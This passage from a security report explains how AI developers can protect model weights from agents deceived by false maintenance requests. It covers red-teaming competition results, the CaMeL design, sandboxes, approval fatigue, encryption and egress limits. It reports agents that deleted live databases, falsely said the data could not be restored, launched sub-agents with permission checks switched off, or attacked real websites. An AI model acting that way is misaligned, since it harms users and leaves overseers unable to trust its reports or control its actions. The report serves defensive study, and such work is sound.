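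The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered manually. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had panicked. Models can produce plausible explanations that don't describe what caused their actions, so this answer is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. An administrator should check the system itself before relying on an agent's account of a failed migration or a lost backup.

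In April 2026, another coding agent deleted a live database, this time with its backups. The agent was Cursor's and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, it was doing routine development work for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, when it found an access token in an unrelated file. The deletion affected businesses that used PocketOS for reservations and payments.

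The PocketOS case shows why an agent can have more access than its official permissions indicate. An agent that can read a file containing a token may also be able to do whatever the token allows. At an AI developer, a forgotten token could likewise give a maintenance agent unintended access to model weights.

The incident closest to a frontier developer's weights happened on an Anthropic computing cluster with what the company called "very sensitive resources". An employee gave an agent an open-ended task there. According to ai.rud.is' summary of the August 2026 risk report, outdated instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that people had submitted to the cluster.

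Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor monitored it automatically, and it discovered the problem only because jobs had disappeared. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check. An agent that quietly copied files would not have drawn attention this way. Published accounts of the incident don't identify the sensitive resources or mention any access to weights.

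The instructions that switched off the checks were old ones that nobody had removed, and had not come from an attacker. An agent cannot tell from the text alone that an instruction is out of date or that a claimed identity is false. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have blocked the permissions change. But thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's monitoring still misses some employees and some activity on such clusters. In thezvi's view, any one mistake of this kind is unlikely, but some such mistake is bound to happen.

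False information about an agent's surroundings can be dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive it. In a set of security evaluations, the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

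Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed. All four models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released products, so the results probably exaggerate the risk from those products. They still show that an agent may act on a false description of its environment as well as on a false claim of identity.

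### What the red-teaming competitions found

Red-teaming competitions, unlike these incidents and breach reports, can show how often false instructions work. Their organisers invite people to attack a system so that its developers can find weaknesses, and they record every attempt.

The AI security company Gray Swan ran the two largest public competitions to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second. Government institutes and leading AI developers helped with both.

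| | First competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Source of hostile text | The user, or material the agent read | Material the agent read |
| Requirement for success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, its reply concealed this |

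In the first competition, participants tried to make agents leak private information, adopt unauthorised goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. The tools were simulated. AI systems judged the results, and human experts reviewed disputed cases.

Planted instructions succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for hostile requests from the user. For forbidden actions, which are closest to the harmful use of a maintenance agent, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. One possible reason is that developers have spent longer training models to refuse harmful requests from users than to distrust the material they read. But participants chose which scenarios to attack, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the gap.

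These rates are shares of user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. This may be why the overall average was 12.7 per cent, even though only about 3.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded.

Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke policy in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. After ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because the organisers reused attacks that had already worked.

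The later competition tested agents that called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled a piece of text that the agent read during an ordinary task. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Agents that called software tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8 per cent, followed by those that operated a computer, at 3.1 per cent, and coding agents, at 2.5 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues thought the rate for coding agents might be lower because their scenarios used records of real coding sessions, which may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, agents may be less reliable in unusual maintenance work than in everyday programming.

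The requirement to conceal the harmful action is especially relevant to maintenance because an administrator may read only an agent's final report that a backup has finished, while the evidence of an extra transfer sits in a long activity log. Dziemian and colleagues considered such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In the competition, a successful attack usually meant that someone who read only the final reply would not have noticed anything wrong.

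The second competition had different scenarios, required concealment and counted individual attempts, all of which affect the rates, so its lower rates don't show that agents became safer. The differences between models within the second competition are more informative, because organisers hid the models' names, most models faced a similar number of participants, and the number of people attacking a model had no clear relationship with how often attacks on it succeeded.

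A model's general ability did not reliably predict its security in either competition. In the later one, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but participants' attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. A developer should therefore test each model it gives access to sensitive systems, instead of assuming that a more capable one will resist false instructions.

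### From one attempt to many

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker keeps trying, as with false requests to staff. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 100 independent attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

The competition results suggest that an attacker's chance of success depends more on whether the maintenance task resembles a vulnerable scenario than on the average success rate. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If they spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, about 1.4 per cent of attempts in those 13 succeeded. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then have about a 76 per cent chance of success in one of the 13 vulnerable scenarios, but about a 27 per cent chance in a scenario chosen at random from all 37.

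Attackers can also reuse an attack that worked on one model against others. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. They worked 2.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL, the most susceptible model. The 44 of these attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 were especially effective, succeeding 44 to 81 per cent of the time against the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If a developer runs several agents on related models, the same attack may work on all of them.

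Attacks that worked once did not always work again on the same model, though at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. A single safe response is therefore weak evidence that an agent will always refuse, so developers should run important tests many times.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the full conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually know less. The organisers also asked for extra filters to be switched off, so a product that uses them may do better. But participants could not continue the conversation and adapt to the agent's answers, as a persistent caller can with a help desk.

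The models in this competition were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. When Gray Swan reran the successful attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rate is a large improvement but is still high for an agent that can reach valuable files.

### Newer measurements

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report released with the model that includes some of the developer's own test results. In one test of destructive actions by agents, Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

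Opus 4.5 also resisted planted instructions better than any other model in the Gray Swan competition. Its 25 per cent failure rate in the other test suggests that an agent can be good at ignoring hostile text and still be careless with its tools. The two tests used different tasks, so subtracting one rate from the other or combining them into an overall score would be misleading.

Mythos Preview did much worse in another test, where the testers had already written part of its response. It behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. Agents often continue work that another person or agent began, so an improvement on ordinary tasks may not carry over to a job that has already gone wrong.

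Anthropic's monitoring of everyday use found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two of every million completions (individual model outputs). This figure counts only the transfers that the monitoring detected. It is not a rate of prompt injection, because an agent might transfer data without permission for other reasons.

### The lack of a test for maintenance pretexts

No public test appears to have measured how often agents comply with maintenance pretexts, or how often false instructions lead them to give access to model weights. The two Gray Swan competitions do not report separate success rates for these cases. The later one included coding tasks in software that engineers use to train language models, such as TRL and veRL, but an agent can work on that software without having permission to read a frontier model's files.

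The competitions also tested actions that clearly went against a policy or the user's interests. In the later one, the harmful action was related to the agent's task but always plainly undesirable. A false maintenance request can be harder to recognise because the requested action may be normal. For example, an impostor might ask an agent to copy weights to a new cluster, as the owner would during a real migration. The published success rates may therefore underestimate how often an agent would comply with a believable maintenance story.

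Access to weights is probably more restricted than access to the simulated tools in a competition. An agent might comply with a request and then fail because it lacks permission to read the files. A useful test would distinguish cases where the agent recognised the false request from cases where access controls stopped it.

Such a test should also include genuine requests, because an agent that refused all maintenance would never follow a false instruction but would be useless. If an agent handled 1,000 genuine requests for every false one and refused 5 per cent of the genuine ones, it would interrupt 50 legitimate jobs for each false request it might stop. Staff might then start overriding the agent by habit.

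## Restricting what an AI agent can do on request

Even the most resistant models follow some planted instructions. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A developer protecting weights should therefore rely first on restrictions that hold whatever the agent believes, and second on the agent's ability to recognise a false request.

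Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes limits on an agent's environment, which determine what it can do, from training and instructions, which affect only what it tends to do. In one internal exercise, a deceived employee passed a harmful request to Claude, which complied in 24 of 25 runs. The employee was a genuine user, so the source of the request gave Claude no reason for suspicion. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have worked.

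### Removing the path to the weights

An AI agent can restart machines or read error logs without access to model weights, and without that access it can't copy them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights.

Removing an agent's permission to read the weights may not be enough if it can change the access rules or install software on a machine that holds them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends listing everything an agent can reach or change, testing its tools separately and in combination, and working out the worst result it could cause before it needs an independent decision. For a maintenance agent, that result should be something like an unnecessary restart, and the agent should not be able to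 finish copying the weights without such a decision.

When a migration requires copying weights, a separate transfer program can copy them. The agent names the model and the destination, and the program accepts only destinations on a fixed list. A deceived agent could still request an unnecessary copy, but it couldn't open the file or send it to a destination that isn't on the list.

This arrangement doesn't suit agents that fine-tune models, because they have to run programs on machines that hold weights. Their developers must depend more on the other restrictions.

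### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority. The paper recommends giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for one task, instead of all the permissions of the person who started it. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from such recommendations, though the ranking came from the experts.

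OpenAI explains how a system can give an agent temporary permissions. When an engineer starts a task, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task covers. The agent's software exchanges this token for a credential that allows one action on one resource and soon expires. If a separate program holds the credential and keeps it out of the text the model reads, the agent can't reveal it in a message.

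The storage system should also make its own check, because a valid credential may permit actions that the task doesn't cover. If something goes wrong, staff have to stop the agent and, as a separate step, cancel its credentials.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside its project folder, and blocks network access by default. Routine commands can then run without a person's approval, and Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, which acts like a separate computer. The code can access only folders the user has shared, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

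Sandboxes can also fail. At Anthropic, widely used isolation software proved dependable, but a network filter the company built itself once let data leave through an approved destination. After Claude models reached real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have a model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

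### Approval enforced outside the model

Some actions need a separate decision even when the agent has permission to take them. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. For an agent that works near weights, the equivalent might be copying a file or changing who has access.

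The system has to block the action until a reviewer decides. If the agent decides when to ask, a false instruction can lead it not to ask. OpenAI also recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

A fixed rule, a person or another model can decide whether to allow an agent's action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. An instruction hidden in a ticket therefore can't reach the classifier directly. If a ticket leads the agent to copy a file that the user never mentioned, the classifier receives the proposed copy along with user messages that don't request it.

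In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees' sessions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

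In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This is worrying for maintenance work, where a user may have approved the general job but not a particular transfer.

Nobody should be able to authorise an AI agent to take certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier's rules forbid it from approving the sending of code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A developer guarding weights could go further and have the storage system block such transfers for everyone who uses the agent.

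### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers also need a simple way to decide when an agent requires supervision. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

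A maintenance agent that reads tickets, can open weight files and can copy them has all three properties. The developer could deny it access to the weights, let it draft transfers for someone else to approve, or allow it to read only trusted material. Meta's example of an internal coding agent takes the last approach, filtering material by author.

That filter would stop a stranger's ticket, but not one from a genuine engineer who believes a false story. Removing the agent's access to weights, or its ability to copy them, is therefore safer against maintenance pretexts.

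Meta acknowledges that the rule targets the worst consequences of prompt injection and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS needed only sensitive access and the ability to change things, so the rule alone would not have prevented those deletions. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

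### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is a more elaborate defence that prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes its main parts:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text.
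3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies security policies written in ordinary code, and allows or denies the action.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise the night's tickets and send the summary to the storage team. The program will read the tickets, summarise them and send one message. An instruction hidden in a ticket could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that copies a file. If it changed the address the message was going to, a suitable policy could block the message.

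Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. For each model and each arrangement, they ran 949 tasks containing planted instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
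| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that beat ordinary CaMeL all worked because one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. A developer would need a similar separation if one agent read maintenance tickets and another worked on storage.

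However, CaMeL reduced agents' success rate on another set of 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's performance on an earlier single-agent test as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the reduction seems to depend heavily on the task.

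Most of the failures happened because the program fixes its steps before it reads the data. This is a serious handicap in fault-finding, where an engineer often can't choose the next test until the last one has finished. Some programs also continued with the wrong data after another agent had, for example, used a different date range from the one requested.

For the two strongest models, few or no attacks worked even without CaMeL, so the added security looks small compared with the drop in completed tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the test rather than immunity to stronger ones. The main argument for CaMeL is that its restriction on new steps doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues also left out the security policies in step 4, so a real system could be more secure but might complete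 fewer tasks.

CaMeL has two limits as a defence against maintenance pretexts. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a deceived engineer asks for a copy of the weights, the program it generates will copy them unless a policy blocks it. It also can't let a ticket's contents freely determine what the agent does. A developer can write the permitted actions in advance and use the ticket to choose which one runs, but a false ticket might trigger the wrong one. None of those actions should export weights without separate approval.

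### Detecting injections and training models to resist them

Injection classifiers look for text that seems designed to redirect an agent. Claude Code's version adds a warning to suspicious material and reminds the agent to do what the user asked. Developers also train the agent's own model to resist such text. Both methods depend on a model's judgement, and published tests have often exaggerated how well they work.

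Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards). The defences used added instructions, special training, filters or hidden checks. In the original evaluations, reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, usually against fixed collections of known attacks. When attackers adapted their approach to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them. More than 500 people also took part in a competition and together found a successful attack in every scenario tested.

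None of the 12 defences restricted an agent's tools the way CaMeL does, so the results are little evidence for or against that approach. Five of the paper's 14 authors also helped design CaMeL. However, the 14 also included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all rely on trained resistance and classifiers in their own products.

Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power, using human testers as well as automated attacks. They ask researchers to try to break their own defences and to make it easy for others to try. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

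Later work on defences has largely accepted this criticism. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the average success rate of attacks on defences for a small open model rose from 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. The paper proposes training models to check whether an action serves the user's task, instead of looking only for suspicious text. This could help against maintenance pretexts, whose wording may look ordinary.

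*RAISED* (2026) presents another training method but claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports an automated adaptive attack that mostly failed to make progress, but sensibly does not treat this as evidence of security.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining several kinds of detection that work in different ways, and for tracking where text came from, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all at once. This should help if the detectors make different mistakes, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

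*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked answers before users received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, recognising a known secret is much easier than recognising an unauthorised maintenance job.

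Current models still need outside restrictions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found none that fully resisted adaptive attacks. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode succeeded. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would perform against an attacker who adapted to them.

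Training can still make an agent less likely to believe false claims of authority. If someone writes in a ticket that the security team has approved a transfer, the agent should look for the approval in a record that person can't edit. If it finds none, it should refuse or ask a human.

The wording of a developer's own instructions also matters. Anthropic now advises evaluators to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If a misconfigured sandbox lets the model reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but a claim that it has no access would be false.

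### A ticket to copy a protected file

Suppose an agent is working through maintenance tickets overnight and accepts a fake one as genuine. The ticket is a request to copy a weight file to a new storage cluster before the old one shuts down.

The agent's task covers reading tickets, checking disks and restarting failed jobs. When it tries to copy the weights file, the program that controls its tools blocks the attempt because copying is outside the task. If someone has defined the task too broadly, the storage system still denies access because the agent has no permission to read weights. The sandbox also blocks connections to destinations that aren't on its allowlist.

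The agent can submit a transfer request instead. The transfer system checks for a planned change from the cluster's owner, finds none, and alerts the security team. If the migration were genuine, the system would find the plan and request approval from two people, as the developer's two-party rule requires.

| Layer | False ticket | Genuine migration | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool control | Refuses the copy | Refuses the copy and directs the agent to the transfer system | Agent, task, ticket and attempted action |
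| Weight storage | Refuses if tool control fails | Gives access only to the transfer program | Identity, file and decision |
| Sandbox | Blocks an unlisted destination | Blocks any direct copy by the agent | Destination and decision |
| Transfer system | Finds no plan, refuses and alerts security | Finds the plan and asks two people | Planned change, rule and decision |
| Human approvers | Receive no request | Check the file, destination and plan | Names, decisions and information shown |
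| Transfer program | Does nothing | Copies the file, then loses access | Amount copied, destination and result |

OpenAI recommends recording who started the work, what the agent attempted, which approvals it needed and what changed. Log entries for the same task should share a task number so that investigators can connect them. The security team can then tell a blocked attempt from a completed transfer. The team should also investigate blocked attempts, because the same ticket may have reached other agents or staff.

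The layers protect less if the cluster's owner also believes the false story and records a planned migration, because the approvers would then see a plan that matches the request. They might still notice something wrong, and the transfer program would block any destination that wasn't on its fixed list.

Developers also monitor agents' activity so that staff can investigate or stop suspicious work.

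### Confirmation fatigue and lost productivity

Anthropic has since tried to measure approval fatigue, also called confirmation fatigue. It found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so it also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a normal prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

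Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the dangerous command, whereas Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, so an engineer protecting weights would probably be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier works.

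Reducing the number of permission prompts helps, but not enough. A sandbox that removed 84 per cent of them would cut 50 prompts to eight, yet the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. The kind of question may matter more than the number. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down for their quality and not their safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a series of small ones.

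The classifier's success does not justify replacing the people who approve access to weights. Gekker and colleagues also warn that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the agents they check. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Restrictions can also fail because people switch them off to get work done. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode is partly meant as a safer alternative. Business users who adopted it submit about 25 per cent more code changes, but they may have been more productive to begin with, and the number of changes is only a rough measure of useful work.

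Gekker and colleagues suggest exploring systems that reduce delays by letting agents act provisionally and undo the work if someone later refuses permission. This could suit an easily reversed configuration change, but it would be a poor way to handle an export of weights, because the developer can't make the recipient give up a copy.

The strictest designs are therefore easiest to justify where a mistake would be permanent. CaMeL would cause about 13 extra failures in every 100 jobs, based on the results for the two strongest models. That is a lot for an agent that restarts machines all night, but an AI developer could reasonably accept it for the few jobs that involve weights.

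## Controlling copies of the weights and outbound traffic

If the cluster's owner and both approvers believe a false migration story, the request will pass every check. The developer can still prevent a theft if the approved request can only produce an encrypted copy in a place the developer controls.

### Keeping track of every copy

A copy inventory records where each copy of the weights is, who is responsible for it, why it exists, which key decrypts it and when to delete it. Without one, nobody can tell whether a file in an unfamiliar storage account is a forgotten backup or a copy made in response to a false request.

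RAND's benchmarks restrict copying more tightly as the security level rises. At SL2, weights must stay on servers, not laptops. Researchers may copy them to another server, but the developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, employees can't make extra copies on their own. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, on machines that run nothing less secure.

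The storage system can enforce a list of approved locations by blocking attempts to write weights anywhere else, even by an engineer with an approved request.

Finding stray copies is harder. A developer can calculate a short fingerprint of each weight file and search for matches, but the fingerprint changes whenever engineers rewrite the file for new chips. The developer therefore also has to search for any very large file that isn't in the inventory.

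A copy that staff made after approving a false request would appear in the inventory as legitimate. Someone outside the team that requested the copy should therefore review each new entry and ask the listed owners whether they recognise it.

SL3 also includes honeypots, such as a fake weight file on a server that no employee has a reason to use. Any attempt to open the file alerts the security team. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective. Honeypots would also do little against a maintenance pretext, because a deceived engineer would copy the real file.

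### Encryption, keys and backups

SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated key management system. Staff and programs doing maintenance can then back up an encrypted file without having its key. If someone tricked a storage administrator into handing over the file, the recipient couldn't run the model.

This works only if different people control the files and the keys. At LastPass, the thief obtained both the backups and the keys needed for them.

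Keys are also tiny. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and 2 terabytes of weights are about 60 billion times larger, so a cap on outbound traffic that would delay the weights for weeks would not noticeably delay a key. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) warned that someone who has copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to decrypt it, and recommended protecting keys in hardware. Such hardware can use a key without revealing it, so an administrator has no key to send to a caller.

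They also recommended changing keys when a model moves from training to serving customers. A new key doesn't protect copies that someone has already taken, because the old key still opens them, so the developer has to destroy the old key too.

Backups of the weights need the same protection as the original. Restoring a backup can create a new readable copy, so it deserves as much scrutiny as exporting the weights. Rinberg and colleagues recommended restricting and logging restores. Staff have to test backups, but they can do so inside the protected environment.

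RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any alternative way to recover keys. This would prevent "break glass" access to them, but a developer that lost a key would also lose the copy of the weights it protects. The developer would therefore need several protected copies with separate keys.

Encryption also doesn't stop someone from using the weights in an approved way. If a deceived engineer starts an authorised program on an authorised machine, the key system will let that program decrypt the weights.

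### Deleting the old copy after a migration

Engineers usually keep the old copy of the weights for a while after a migration in case the new cluster fails. It can easily be left there after it is no longer needed, so the team should set a deletion date before copying starts, and the inventory system should alert someone if the copy still exists after that date.

Deleting the file may not be enough, because storage systems often keep snapshots and duplicates on other disks, and a cloud provider may control the disks. A more reliable method is to encrypt each copy with its own key and destroy that key when the copy is no longer needed. Any leftover pieces of the encrypted file are then unreadable, including forgotten ones. The method fails if someone kept another copy of the key or saved the decrypted weights elsewhere.

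Before deleting the old copy, the team needs to confirm that the new one is complete, or a genuine migration could destroy the model. Rinberg and colleagues recommended signing model files cryptographically and checking the signature before deployment, which would reveal missing or altered data. After the deletion, a second person should verify it by checking the key system's records, trying to load the old copy and looking for snapshots.

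### Using weights without reading them

RAND's SL3 benchmark bans direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff, because an engineer can't hand over a file they can't read. It proposes three other ways for staff to work with the weights.

| Arrangement | What staff can do | What prevents copying | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Run or fine-tune the model through a few fixed operations | Security staff check that the operations are hard to misuse | Little freedom for unusual research |
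| Output quota | Run any code alongside the weights | Only a small amount of data can leave | Researchers must ration their results |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited results | No outside connections, and no electronic devices in or out of the room | Expensive and hard to expand |

A function that returns only one weight per call is unsafe if staff can call it without limit, because they could copy the whole file one weight at a time. A review therefore has to cover how often staff can call a function as well as how much each call returns.

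The quota can be fairly generous to one person. RAND gave the example of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 167 years to remove 2 terabytes. RAND also suggested limiting the number of accounts with a quota, for example to 50. Someone who controlled all 50 would need 40 months to remove the same amount.

However, 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. This is far more than the 1 per cent a year that the researchers suggested as a total for this kind of environment. A developer therefore needs an overall cap as well as individual quotas.

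RAND's researchers noted that much existing software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights. Engineers will often have genuine reasons to ask for exceptions, which makes a false one harder to recognise. The researchers proposed allowing no more than 20 people to copy the weights. Their experts disagreed about how far to cut access in general. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

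### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by running the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the key system releases the decryption key, the hardware provides attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what code is running and where.

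A deceived administrator at a cloud provider could then restart a machine but couldn't read the weights in its memory.

RAND's SL4 benchmark requires the hardware to generate the key itself and never release it. The hardware must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers, and it must resist physical attacks. The versions available on AI chips in 2024 did not meet the last condition.

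An attacker could still defeat confidential computing by using a maintenance pretext to persuade staff to sign a harmful update, which would then pass attestation. Confidential computing also doesn't protect copies of the weights outside the protected hardware, or stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, but the paper describes a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and working systems. Developers have to manage keys for many machines, and different makes of chip lack a common attestation standard. Security staff also have trouble investigating incidents when they can't look inside the protected environment.

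Gekker and colleagues also doubt that current systems would withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. Even advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. They propose a stronger alternative called a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing inside. It would have no operating system and no command for exporting weights, so an administrator could not grant a false request for them.

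The complete module is probably several years away. RAND's researchers proposed a similar device in 2024 but left open whether and how it should copy weights to another device when a developer needs more capacity. Any mechanism for copying them would need its own protection against false migration requests.

### How egress limits buy time

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. The minimum time for a transfer is the amount of data divided by the permitted speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 18.5 days.

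| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

The last column shows why a limit needs a safety margin. RAND's researchers recommended setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, partly because a thief may not need all of them. They thought that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

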